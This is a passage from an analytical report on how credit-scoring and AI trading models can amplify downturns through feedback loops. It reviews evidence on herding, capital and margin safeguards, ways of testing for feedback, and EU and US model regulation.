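Meng and Chen's main data are the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list their holdings. The reports cover 10,957 managers and 99.5 million holdings from 2013 to 2024. They don't record whether a manager uses AI, so Meng and Chen infer φ from the growing similarity of managers' portfolios. On a scale from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (identical portfolios), the average similarity of two portfolios rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 between then and 2022. It reached 0.131 in mid-2020. The overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose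 from 38% to 52%.

The argument is partly circular because the estimate of AI use comes from portfolios becoming more alike, which is what the theory predicts AI will cause. The estimate therefore can't also test the theory. Portfolios may have converged for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds or of a few very large technology companies. Meng and Chen report checks for both.

Meng and Chen also try to isolate the effect of AI by comparing managers who differed before the technology spread. They measure "technology receptivity" as the share of a manager's 2013–2015 portfolio in the 50 most widely held shares. But this mainly measures how conventional the portfolio was, and conventional managers might have moved closer together without AI. Meng and Chen call the result suggestive and accept that their tests can't exclude such explanations.

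The estimate of ρ comes from returns, which differed 36% less between pairs of managers who used AI than between other pairs. In the model, this corresponds to a ρ of 0.60, assuming that the two groups' individual errors are about equally large. If managers with similar investment styles were also more likely to use AI, some of the similarity in returns would come from style.

Of the three estimates, β has the weakest basis, as Meng and Chen say. They derive it from how long gaps persist between share prices and values based on analysts' forecasts. But such gaps can persist because analysts and traders take time to absorb news, even if prices have no effect on companies. If half of the estimated β came from this delay, r would be between 0.075 and 0.175, and the extra losses would be 8–21% instead of 18–54%.

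One test separates the theory that AI systems share errors from the older explanation that leverage forces investors to sell. If AI systems share the same errors at all times, differences in returns among managers who use AI should be about as large in a crisis as in calm periods. If leverage is the cause, the differences should grow in a crisis, because some managers have to sell sooner than others. Among managers who used AI, the differences were 1.08 times as large in stressed quarters as in calm ones, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Among the rest, they were 1.41 times as large. This pattern fits the theory of shared errors, but the period includes few stressed quarters, and failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there was none.

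Quarterly data also can't show whether AI traders sold together within minutes or days, which is the behaviour the theory describes. The paper's figures for trading within the day come from its own model. Its larger simulation, with 500 institutions over about 20 years, produced a worst price fall of 13.8% when AI use and similarity were low and 39.8% when both were high. But when the simulated institutions chose for themselves whether to use AI, its use rose from 10% to only 40.5%, well below the 70% Meng and Chen infer for real markets.

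In Meng and Chen's equations, β measures how prices change the value of the asset, which is the third link in the loop. Even a perfect estimate of β would not show the fourth link, that AI systems learn from prices they have moved, though Meng and Chen describe retraining on such prices as a central part of the loop. Researchers could test the fourth link by comparing two copies of a trading system after a crash, one retrained on the crash prices and one not. An outage at a major AI provider would offer a different test, because many traders would briefly lose their predictions at once.

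### How far banks and traders use AI

These effects can be large only if AI influences many lending and trading decisions. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, most of the 85 EU banks surveyed in spring 2023 neither used AI nor planned to use it soon. The banks that used it did so most often for customer support, fraud detection, money laundering checks and sorting customers into groups. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that this survey was already out of date when they wrote. Investment managers mainly used AI to support human decisions, and the few funds that advertised using it performed no better or worse than others. Among insurers, 50% used AI in non-life business and 24% in life insurance by 2024.

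British figures from October 2026 show wider use, though mostly under human control. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked firms about AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results:

| What the agents may do | Firms that use them |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
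| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These are percentages of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents handle or how many of them trade or lend. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers their use limited in the most important financial functions. In its April 2026 *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank told Parliament that firms were not yet using generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risks might grow quickly.

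The Bank of England is mainly concerned about AI agents that respond alike to the same triggers. Its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, has warned that such agents "could amplify volatility in stress", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents might also collude or threaten the supply of liquidity. These are warnings about what could happen, and the Bank is still gathering evidence. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's tests will focus on herding, and that it is working with the Bank for International Settlements to study AI agents that manage portfolios in simulated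 markets.

According to Meng and Chen, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, were among those that identified convergence between AI systems as an emerging concern in 2024. The Board has since drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption.

Cecchetti and colleagues match features of AI with five sources of systemic risk, such as leverage and common exposures. They judge that model uniformity worsens four of the five, but they don't estimate how strong any of these links are. They also note that uniformity is older than AI. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and four companies sell more than half of all financial risk management systems.

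Investors can also move together without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds that use borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bond markets. When some of them cut their borrowing in autumn 2026, their sales apparently helped push up French bond yields. A study of herding by AI traders would therefore need to compare them with human traders in similar positions.

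### Language models in laboratory markets

AI traders might herd less than the people they replace. In laboratory markets, where participants trade an artificial asset whose true value the experimenter knows, human traders often push the price well above that value and then sell in a crash. Language models behave differently, as the title of *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) indicates. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reviews this research and suggests that the models may be too rational to reproduce the anomalies typical of human markets.

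If so, AI traders could make booms smaller, which would leave less to unwind in a crash. But rational traders who all estimate an asset's value in the same way will still all want to sell when bad news lowers that estimate. Their instructions also affect how they trade. The same review cites work by Lopez-Lira (2025) in which language models consistently followed instructions to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers. Value investors buy when the price falls below their estimate, which steadies the market, while momentum traders sell because the price is falling.

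Laboratory markets also usually leave out the third link. The experimenter decides what the asset pays, so heavy selling can't damage the company behind it, and traders without debts face no margin calls. Calm trading under these conditions is limited evidence that a market would stay calm when falling prices force people to sell.

### Credit models that use machine learning

Lending may change next. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* named credit decisions among the likely uses of advanced AI over the coming years. Whether this would make lenders tighten credit more in a downturn depends on what the new models do better than current ones.

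If AI models mainly detect a slump sooner, for example by reading firms' bank accounts every day, they will probably behave like KMV's point-in-time estimates, and risk scores would rise earlier and further for almost everyone. If they are mainly better at telling firms apart, lenders might tighten less. Suppose a slump raises the average default risk of a hundred firms from 2% to 6%. An older model gives every firm a score of 6%, and a bank with a cut-off of 5% reduces credit to all of them. A better model separates the 20 firms whose risk has risen to 22% from the 80 whose risk is still 2%. The average is still 6%, but the bank reduces credit to only 20 firms.

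The bank would also need less capital with the better model. For 2.5-year loans to large companies, the Basel formula requires about €12.80 of capital per €100 lent if every firm scores 6%, but an average of about €11.20 with the two separate scores. But the 20 weak firms would be worse off, especially if other banks used the same model and turned them away too.

A lender could find out which effect is larger by applying an old and a new model to the same borrowers twice, first using only the data available at the end of 2019 and then only the data available in mid-2020. It would need to record the average rise in estimated risk, the number of firms that crossed the cut-off and the change in required capital. If several lenders ran the test on the same firms, they could also see how often all the new models rejected a firm that later repaid its loans.

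## Ways to weaken the feedback and what they cost

A credit model that identifies the weak firms can limit the damage in a slump, but lenders and regulators can also weaken the feedback without a better model. They can make the estimates react less, make decisions depend less on the estimates, or build up reserves in good years. Most of these remedies have a drawback in good years, usually that banks or traders have to hold more capital or margin.

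### Penalising large estimates

Hardt adds a penalty to retraining. Instead of minimising only the squared error, the analyst minimises the squared error plus d times the square of the prediction. This divides each update by 1 + d:

next prediction = (s + b × prediction) / (1 + d)

The stable point is then s/(1 + d − b). In the earlier example of a lasting slump, where s was 3% and b was 0.4, predictions and defaults both settled at 5%. With d = 0.2, the prediction settles at 3/0.8, or 3.75%, and defaults settle at 3 + 0.4 × 3.75, or 4.5%. The model is now less accurate because it always predicts too few defaults, but fewer borrowers default.

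| Penalty d | Prediction | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 0.2 | 3.75% | 4.50% |
| 0.4 | 3.00% | 4.20% |
| 0.8 | 2.14% | 3.86% |
| Extremely large | Almost 0% | Almost 3.00% |

Hardt instead uses the penalty to make retraining converge when feedback is strong. Retraining converges if the absolute value of b is less than 1 + d. If s is 2% and b is 1.2, ordinary retraining makes the estimates climb without limit. With a penalty of d = 0.5, they settle at 6.67%, though 10% of borrowers then default. Hardt does not claim that the penalty benefits borrowers, but the formula implies that it does, though only when b is positive. If s is 3% and b is −0.4 because high scores bring help, a penalty of 0.2 raises defaults from 2.14% to 2.25%, since fewer firms get help.

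When d equals b, as in the third row of the table, the prediction equals the underlying rate of 3%. Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli (2025), in *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning*, find something similar for models with many features. They measure a model's error on data it has not influenced. When data are plentiful and the feedback is fairly weak, the best penalty is proportional to the average feedback strength. If the feedback is stronger for some features than for others, a single penalty can't correct them all. If the feedback is negative on average, the best penalty is negative too, which inflates the predictions. To choose the penalty, a bank would therefore need to know at least the sign of b, which is hard to estimate in a slump.

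If the bank raised the penalty until every prediction was practically zero, as the arithmetic in the table implies it should, it would set nothing aside for losses and could no longer tell a sound firm from one with no chance of repaying.

Even a modest penalty may stop working once loan officers notice that defaults are always a fifth higher than predicted. If they multiply each score by 1.2 before acting on it, defaults return to 5%. The bank could instead openly use 3.75% for decisions about credit lines and 4.5% for expected losses. But provisions based on the higher number would reduce its capital, which might lead it to tighten lending anyway.

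The penalty also softens the slump less than the table suggests, because it lowers estimates in good years too. Before the slump, when s is 2%, it reduces defaults from 3.33% to 3.0%, which is already two-thirds of the half-point gain. Over a three-period slump, excess defaults total 4.5 points with the penalty and 5.0 without it.

A lender could instead penalise the distance between the prediction and the long-run default rate. Like through-the-cycle estimates, its estimates would then be right in normal times and rise less in a slump. Excess defaults from the temporary slump would again total 4.5 points.

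### Making decisions depend less on the estimate

A bank can leave its model alone and use only the ranking, for example by reviewing the credit lines of the riskiest 5% of its customers every year, whatever their scores. The number of reviews then stays the same when scores rise in a slump. Hardt analyses a related method that rescales all the predictions to the same overall size after each round of retraining. If the feedback is positive and equally strong for everyone, the predictions then converge to the ranking by underlying rates, however strong the feedback is. But a bank that reviews a fixed share of its customers will review too few firms in a severe slump and perhaps too many in a boom.

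Regulators can limit how far a bank's capital requirement falls when its model reports low risk. Once fully phased in, the output floor in the Basel Committee's 2017 reforms will keep a bank's total risk-weighted assets at or above 72.5% of what the standardised approach would give. The floor raises the requirement before a recession, so the requirement jumps less when the recession comes.

How much an output floor helps depends on the standard weights. In the German figures from 2008, the average modelled risk weight rose from 43.7% to 50.4%. The table shows how much capital a floor would have required per €100 of loans under two assumptions about the average standard weight. The lower assumption, 61.6%, is the average for German loans that still had fixed weights.

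| | Before the crisis | In the crisis | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | €3.50 | €4.03 | €0.53 |
| Floor, standard weight of 61.6% | €3.57 | €4.03 | €0.46 |
| Floor, standard weight of 100% | €5.80 | €5.80 | None |

With the higher standard weight, the floor removes the increase, but the bank needs about two-thirds more capital before the crisis. The floor has little effect with the lower standard weight. It does not prevent further increases once the modelled weights exceed it.

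A floor that binds makes capital requirements less useful for pricing risk. Under the Basel formula, a 2.5-year loan to a large company needs about €2.40 of capital per €100 lent if the chance of default is 0.1%, and about €5.60 if it is 0.5%. If the standard weight is 100% and all the bank's loans are this safe, the floor requires an average of €5.80 whichever kind the bank holds. This gives banks back an incentive to hold riskier loans, even though Basel II was meant to remove it.

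A leverage ratio goes further by requiring the same capital for every asset, whatever its risk. Behn and colleagues write in their 2013 draft that a simple leverage ratio would solve the procyclicality problem but break the link between capital and actual risk. They thought the 3% ratio then under discussion in Europe was so low that it would act only as a backstop, leaving risk-based requirements to determine most banks' capital.

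### Margin floors and buffers

Clearing houses face the same choice between higher margins in calm markets and larger margin calls in a crisis. EU rules require them to use at least one of three safeguards, which the European Systemic Risk Board (2015) describes:

- a margin buffer, at least 25% of the calculated margin, that the clearing house may use up temporarily when requirements rise sharply
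- a weight of at least 25% on data from a period of market stress
- a floor based on volatility over ten years

Suppose a trader has a position of €200,000 and the clearing house sets margin at 2.33 times daily volatility. Volatility was 4% in the stressed period and has averaged 2.5% over ten years. The table shows the margin if volatility rises from 2% to 3% and then to 4%, assuming the clearing house applies the stress weight by averaging the two margins.

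| Safeguard | Volatility 2% | Volatility 3% | Volatility 4% | Largest single increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €9,320 | €13,980 | €18,640 | €4,660 |
| 25% buffer | €11,650 | €13,980 | €18,640 | €4,660 |
| 25% weight on stressed data | €11,650 | €15,145 | €18,640 | €3,495 |
| Ten-year floor | €11,650 | €13,980 | €18,640 | €4,660 |

All three safeguards raise the trader's margin by €2,330 in calm markets and reduce the total increase by the same amount. The buffer and the floor halve the first margin call but don't change the second. The stress weight spreads the increase evenly, so the largest call is smaller. But if volatility rose above 4%, the stress weight would leave the margin lower than the latest data implied. Higher margins in calm markets also help by limiting how much traders can borrow when measured risk is low.

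The EU rules were already in force in March 2020, when initial margin at clearing houses worldwide rose by about 40%. They evidently did not prevent large margin calls, although the increase might have been larger without the rules. The European Central Bank (2019) had suggested basing a floor on a standardised margin model, similar to the output floor for bank capital.

International standard setters have since concentrated on making margin calls easier to predict. BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (January 2025) makes ten proposals on how clearing houses disclose, govern and review their margin models, and on what clearing members tell their clients and the clearing houses. A trader who can estimate next week's margin under various market conditions can keep enough cash ready and may not have to sell. The proposals therefore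 act mainly on the third link, in which tighter decisions worsen the outcome. When the report came out, the standard setters had not yet decided how to implement them.

The usual margin model for trades that don't go through a clearing house had the opposite problem in March 2020, when it reacted too slowly. A companion report makes eight recommendations on variation margin and the responsiveness of such models, according to A&O Shearman's *International bodies report on streamlining variation margin processes* (2025).

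### Spain's provisions for bad years

In 2000, Spain began requiring its banks to build reserves in good years, a system known as dynamic provisioning. Banks already had to make specific provisions for loans in trouble. Under the new formula, a bank whose specific provisions for the year were below their average over the last lending cycle paid the difference into a fund, and it drew on the fund in years when they were above that average. The formula also added an amount for growth in lending.

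Suppose specific provisions average 0.5% of a bank's loans a year. In a boom year the bank needs only 0.1%, so it pays 0.4% into the fund. In a bad year it needs 1.2% and takes 0.7% out. Leaving aside the amount for growth, provisions reduce its profit by 0.5% of its loans in both years, as long as the fund lasts. For each type of loan, the regulator set one average for all banks, so a bank could not change it by changing its own risk model.

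*Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) shows how much the formula smoothed provisions. Specific provisions rose from around 0.05% of total credit in 2007 to more than 0.5% in 2009. Total provisions, which also include payments into and out of the funds, rose only from about 0.15% to about 0.35%.

The researchers used Spain's credit register, which covers nearly all business loans, to find out whether the system also affected lending. Banks had different mixes of loans, so the same formula required some to set aside more than others. As in the German study, they compared lending to the same firm by banks that the rules affected differently. To study the system's introduction in 2000, they applied the formula to each bank's loans at the end of 1998, before banks could adjust to it.

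In good times, the requirement did little to restrain the boom because firms borrowed elsewhere. Banks that had to set aside more reduced their lending to a given firm, but three quarters later the firm's total credit was no lower. Banks also made smaller cuts to firms with more debt, so the higher requirement may have shifted some credit towards riskier borrowers.

After 2008, firms found it much harder to switch banks, and the reserves mattered more. Jimenez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, estimate the effect of an extra percentage point of buffer at a firm's banks:

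| Outcome for the firm | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Credit | 9 |
| Employment | 6 |
| Chance of survival | 1 |

A full point is a large difference, because in the working paper the funds averaged 1.17% of banks' assets at the end of 2007, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to about 2 points of credit and 1.4 points of employment. The reserves also didn't prevent a credit crunch, since the average firm's committed credit fell by about 27% between early 2008 and the end of 2009.

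These results support the third link better than the German and euro-area studies do, because they connect the supply of credit to whether firms survived. However, like the German results on firms' total borrowing, they don't come from comparisons within the same firm. The researchers could only control for firms' observable characteristics, although in their analysis of individual loans, these controls gave similar results to the same-firm comparison.

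In late 2008, the authorities also lowered the minimum size of the funds from 33% to 10% of banks' expected loan losses, so banks could use more of their reserves. In the working paper, firms whose banks had been close to the old minimum then received about 6 points more credit than other firms. But the extra lending went especially to small firms with little capital. Jiménez and colleagues say this is consistent with "gambling for resurrection", in which a weak bank takes large risks because it has little left to lose.

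### Capital buffers that regulators can release

Basel III added a countercyclical capital buffer in 2010. National authorities raise it when credit grows quickly and release it in a downturn. Officials decide when to change this buffer, whereas Spain's formula worked largely automatically.

In the earlier example, a mild recession forced a bank with loans of 100 and capital of 8.8 to cut lending by about 9%. If a countercyclical buffer of 1% had led it to hold capital of 9.8, it would have 9.3 left after its losses. If the authorities then release the buffer, that is enough to support loans of 101, so the bank doesn't need to cut lending. If they don't, it can support loans of only about 90 and has to shrink as much as before.

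Authorities had only small buffers to release when the pandemic began. De Nora, Pereira and colleagues report in *From losses to buffer* that in late 2019 the buffers announced in the euro area's banking union averaged 0.23% of risk-weighted assets. With a buffer of that size, the bank in the example would still have to cut lending by about 7%. Authorities freed more than €140 billion of capital during the pandemic, mostly by relaxing other requirements, and only €6 billion of it came from domestic countercyclical buffers.

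De Nora and colleagues also cite evidence that the capital relief supported lending. Banks closer to their combined minimum and buffer requirements had slower credit growth during the pandemic, apparently because they were reluctant to use buffers that the authorities had not released. Allowing banks to use a buffer may therefore do little to support lending.

Behn and colleagues doubt that a countercyclical buffer would have helped against the shock of 2008. The authorities have to foresee trouble to build the buffer in time, and German officials could not have foreseen a shock that came from abroad. Even when the authorities let banks hold less capital, investors may not accept it in a crisis.

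The usual guide for setting the buffer is how far the ratio of credit to GDP is above its long-run trend, but this can also mislead. Repullo (2012), in *Cyclical Adjustment of Capital Requirements*, warns that this measure tends to move opposite to economic growth and might worsen procyclicality. If credit is 150% of GDP and GDP falls by 5% while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 158%. An official who followed the guide mechanically might then raise the buffer in a recession.

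Many authorities now set a positive buffer rate even when credit is growing normally, so that they can release the buffer after an unforeseen shock. De Nora and colleagues count ten banking union countries with such a policy, with target rates from 0.5% to 2%. To estimate a suitable rate, they use data on 318 euro-area banks from 2005 to 2019 to separate losses related to the credit cycle from losses unexplained by the cycle. The unexplained losses imply a normal rate of 1.1–1.8%. With rates set by this method, most euro-area countries would have had a buffer in place when the pandemic began.

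This answers part of the objection about sudden shocks, because the buffer no longer depends on a forecast. But officials still have to release it quickly, and releasing it makes banks riskier. Repullo studies this trade-off in a model where bank failures harm the wider economy. In the model, the regulator's best response when banks lose capital is to lower requirements. Keeping them unchanged makes the surviving banks safer but causes a large fall in investment.

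A permanent buffer also costs money in normal years. If shareholders' funds cost 8% a year more than deposits, as Repullo and Suarez assume, a 1% buffer costs about 8 cents a year per €100 of risk-weighted assets. That seems cheap if the buffer prevents a 9% cut in lending, but banks may pass the cost on to borrowers in every year without a crisis.

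## Testing and regulating AI systems that change their own data

Whether a buffer, a floor or a penalty is worthwhile depends on how strong the feedback is. A lender's usual monitoring, which compares predictions with outcomes, doesn't reveal that strength. The table makes this comparison for the retrained model in the earlier example, where a slump raises the underlying default rate from 2% to 3% and the feedback strength b is 0.4.

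| Period of the slump | Prediction | Defaults | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33% | 4.33% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4.33% | 4.73% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 4.73% | 4.89% | 0.16 |

The model seems to improve every period on a dashboard that shows only its error, yet defaults keep rising. A frozen model would look worse because its error would stay at one point, but defaults would hold at 4.33%. Measures of ranking can also mislead, since van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harm to patients can raise a model's AUC.

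### What to record

A lender can see the harm only if it knows what it did with each prediction and what happened to similar borrowers when it ignored the model. Suppose the furniture makers' bank scores many similar firms in March but shows its loan officers only a random half of the scores.

| | Prediction | Action | Firms that default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer sees the score | 6% | Cuts the credit line | 10% |
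| Officer does not see the score | 6% | Leaves the line open | 6% |

With only the first row, the bank's analysts would refit the model, as they did before. From the second row, they can see that the prediction was right for firms that kept their credit, and that the cuts added four defaults per hundred firms.

The bank should save each prediction and the model version on the day of the decision, because a later version may score the same firm differently. It also needs to follow firms after they stop being customers, for example through a credit register or public insolvency records. Otherwise, it will count a firm that repays its loan under pressure and fails a year later as a success.

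### Estimating feedback from past predictions

The cheapest test is Hardt's method, mentioned earlier, which needs only three predictions in a row as long as the underlying rate s and the feedback strength b stay constant:

b = (third prediction − second prediction) / (second prediction − first prediction)

In the example, the predictions are 3.33%, 4.33% and 4.73%. They rise by 1.00 and then 0.40 percentage points, so b is 0.40 divided by 1.00, or 0.4. The method works because the second and third predictions each equal s plus b times the previous prediction. Subtracting the second from the third removes s and leaves b times the first change.

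The bank can then calculate the underlying rate as 4.33 − 0.4 × 3.33, or 3%, and the stable point as 3/(1 − 0.4), or 5%. So after two rounds of retraining, when defaults are still 4.73%, it knows that further retraining would move them toward 5%. If the bank uses a penalty d, it has to multiply the ratio by 1 + d to get b. It can also repeat the calculation for each type of borrower.

But s rarely stays constant in a downturn. Suppose the slump deepens and s rises from 3% to 3.5% before the last round. The third prediction is then 5.23%. The formula gives a b of 0.9, so the bank would expect defaults to reach 13.3%, although the true stable point is 5.8%. If conditions ease instead and s falls to 2.6%, the third prediction is 4.33%, the same as the second. The formula then gives a b of zero, so the bank would conclude that its model has no effect on defaults.

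Hardt's general equation has one extra term for the change in s and another for any change in b, and a series of predictions isn't enough to separate these terms from the feedback. The feedback strength may well change in a slump, because firms that lose their credit have fewer other lenders to turn to.

Chance adds to the problem even in a steady economy. With 10,000 borrowers in each round, the estimate of b in the example has a standard error of about 0.3, so a true value of 0.4 could easily produce an estimate of 0.1 or 0.7.

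### Comparing similar borrowers in the same period

A lender can avoid the problem of changing conditions by using two predictions at the same time. Suppose officers use the old score of 3.33% for a random half of the borrowers and the new score of 4.33% for the rest. If s is 3%, the two groups default at rates of 4.33% and 4.73%, and if s is 3.5%, at 4.83% and 5.23%. The scores differ by one point and the default rates differ by 0.40 points in both cases, so b is 0.4 however bad the slump is.

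A bank can go further by keeping a holdout group, a random sample of cases in which nobody acts on the model. Comparing this group with the other cases shows how the whole policy affects those borrowers, including any help that a high score brings. A bank needs about 720 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 6% and 10% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 42,000 in each group to detect the difference between 4.33% and 4.73% that one round of retraining makes. A single bank may therefore have enough firms to tell whether cutting credit lines does harm, but too few to tell whether its latest update made things slightly worse.

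The holdout need not cost the bank money. If firms that default owe €120,000 when their lines are open and €100,000 when the bank has cut them, six defaults with open lines leave the bank with €720,000 of troubled loans, and ten defaults with cut lines leave it with €1 million. In that case, the cuts hurt the bank as well as its customers. But if the cuts caused only one extra default, the bank would have €700,000 of troubled loans and be slightly better off. It can't know which is true before it runs the test. When a high score brings help instead of cuts, the holdout puts the firms in it at a disadvantage, because they go without that help.

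Holdout groups can also test the fourth link, in which worse outcomes raise the next estimate. The bank trains one copy of its next model on the holdout cases and another on the cases in which officers used the scores. If the first copy estimates a 6% risk for furniture makers and the second estimates 10%, the extra four percentage points come from the bank's decisions. The first copy also better predicts how firms fare when the bank does not cut their credit.

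The bank could instead release each new model region by region, in random order. A staggered release can capture damage that spreads between local firms, which a holdout group within one region may miss. If the timber supplier sells to firms in both groups, its default hurts both. But firms in the same region tend to prosper or fail together, so each extra firm adds less information. Suppose each region has 100 firms, and defaults by any two of them have a correlation of 0.02. The bank then needs about 2,100 firms in each group instead of 720 to detect the same difference between 6% and 10%. It also has to delay an update that may be an improvement, and it loses the comparison once the last region has switched.

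Random variation near a cut-off usually costs less. A bank that cuts credit lines for firms scoring above 8% could decide by lottery for those scoring between 7% and 9%, where its own rule implies the decision matters least. The test shows how cutting credit affects these borderline firms, but not firms that score 2% or 20%. This gap is serious because Duarte and Fonseca found that the harm from lower credit scores was concentrated among people who had already had trouble with debt.

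A lottery can also steady the estimates. In the earlier example, a bank helped every firm that scored above 5%, and its scores kept alternating between 6% and 3%. If the bank instead raises the chance of help gradually, from zero at a score of 3% to 100% at 7%, its scores swing less with each retraining and settle at about 4.7%. At that score, 43% of firms get help and 4.7% default. With a narrower range, from 4% to 6%, the chance of help would change so sharply with the score that the swings would continue.

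### Simulating a slump with the feedback switched on

A bank can run a simulation without treating any real customer differently. In an ordinary stress test, the bank assumes a rise in defaults and calculates its losses. To include the effect of its own lending on defaults, it has to apply its actual lending rules to simulated borrowers, let each cut in credit change the borrower's chance of default, and retrain the model on the results.

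Suppose defaults start at 3.33% and a long slump raises the underlying rate by one percentage point. The result depends on the value of b that the bank assumes.

| Assumed b | Defaults once retraining settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.33% |
| 0.2 | 4.58% |
| 0.4 | 5.00% |
| 0.6 | 5.83% |

The simulation shows the bank how strong the feedback would have to be before losses became intolerable, and it can expose a dangerous cut-off before a real slump does. It doesn't show which row is true. Its main drawbacks are the work of building it and the risk that managers will treat an assumed b as a measured one. A bank can reduce that risk by taking b from an experiment, though a value measured in a good year may be too low for a bad one.

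### Why a small trial can miss the largest effects

Suppose 6% of firms default if they have credit and 16% default if they don't. One bank tests a stricter model on a few hundred firms. Three-quarters of those that lose their credit borrow elsewhere, so 8.5% of them default, and the bank measures an increase of 2.5 percentage points. If every bank then adopts the same model, the firms it rejects have nowhere else to borrow, and the increase is 10 points, four times what the bank measured in its trial.

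Comparing the two groups may understate the harm. If the failures spread through suppliers and customers, defaults might rise by two points in both groups. The difference between them would remain 10 points, although the total harm to the firms that lost credit would be 12. A trial can also overstate the harm. When one furniture maker fails for lack of credit, its rivals may take over its orders and gain some of the business it lost.

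Researchers can measure some of these effects by varying the share of borrowers the model is applied to, such as 10% in some regions and 90% in others. If firms the model isn't applied to default more often in the 90% regions, the damage is spreading to them. This method works only for effects that stay within a region. When many funds sell the same asset, its price falls everywhere, so there is no unaffected region to compare against.

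### A guarantee for changing a threshold

Lenders may want to limit risk while they are still learning how people respond. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, offer a procedure that leaves the model alone and adjusts only the threshold for acting on it. A lender starts with a threshold so strict that it can't lose anything, such as lending to nobody, and loosens it in steps. Before each step, it calculates a cautious estimate of its loss at the new threshold:

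cautious estimate = loss implied by current data + sampling allowance + τ × change in threshold

Here τ is an allowance for how strongly people react to the change. The lender may loosen the threshold as long as the total stays within its limit.

Suppose a bank lends to applicants with scores up to 10% and wants bad loans to make up no more than 3% of all applications. From its current data, it estimates that raising the cutoff to 13% would give a rate of 2.35%. It adds 0.3 points for sampling error and another 0.3 for the change in cutoff (three points multiplied by a τ of 0.1). The total is 2.95%, which is under the limit, so the bank can raise the cutoff, collect new data and repeat the process.

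Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the bank chooses, such as 95%, its expected loss stays within the limit at every step. The procedure also ends with an expected loss close to the limit, so the bank isn't needlessly strict. They tested the procedure in numerical experiments on credit default.

The guarantee holds only if τ is larger than people's true sensitivity to the threshold, which the bank normally doesn't know. Li and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the field to judge the likely range of this sensitivity. If applicants in the example react four times as strongly as the bank assumed, bad loans could reach 3.55%. The procedure also assumes that the data depend on the threshold but not on the date, so a recession between two steps can make the guarantee fail.

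Credit raises two further difficulties. The calculation needs outcomes for a random sample of all applicants, including those the current threshold rejects, but a bank has no repayment data for applicants it rejects, and none at all if it lends to nobody. It would need outside data or some loans approved at random, like those the online lender Monedo made in Spain. The credit example also counts only the lender's losses, so refusing everyone is treated as perfectly safe. In a slump, a bank could meet its limit by rejecting more firms, and the calculation would not include those firms' failures.

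### What current rules require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. As worded on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires developers to prevent or minimize the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" and to take suitable measures against any such loops.

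Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include scoring the creditworthiness of individuals but not of companies. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws. The Act will cover most systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that deploys a model in mid-2027 and afterwards only refits it might therefore stay outside the rule, depending on whether regulators treat refitting as such a change. It is also unclear whether a model that a bank refits every spring "continues to learn" in the Act's sense.

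The word "biased" matters most for downturns. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes feedback loops as one cause of distribution shift, in which a model receives data unlike the data it was trained on. But at a stable point, the data no longer shift. A model that predicts 5% defaults when 5% of borrowers default is not statistically biased, even if only 4.33% would have defaulted under the frozen model. On a narrow reading, its developer could comply by testing for accuracy and for unfair treatment of particular groups, without comparing borrowers' outcomes with and without the model.

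Technical standards may determine how developers must test for feedback. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, describes a European standard on accuracy and robustness that was still in development. The Act will also require developers to report serious incidents. The preamble, reproduced in the AI Act Explorer, lists deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights obligations, but not a general contraction of credit.

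American bank regulators take a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011 and is mainly relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. It covers traditional statistical models and most machine learning, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The guidance is not enforceable. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, says that ignoring the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act against unsafe practices caused by poor control of models.

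SR 26-2 recommends "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, as in the dashboard at the start of this section. If the two differ persistently, the suggested remedies include recalibrating or redeveloping the model. At the furniture makers' bank, recalibration raised the estimate from 6% to 10%. Under the guidance, an accurate model can still be risky if a bank misuses it. However, the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences and focuses on risks to the bank, so it gives the bank little reason to look for harm to a customer's supplier.

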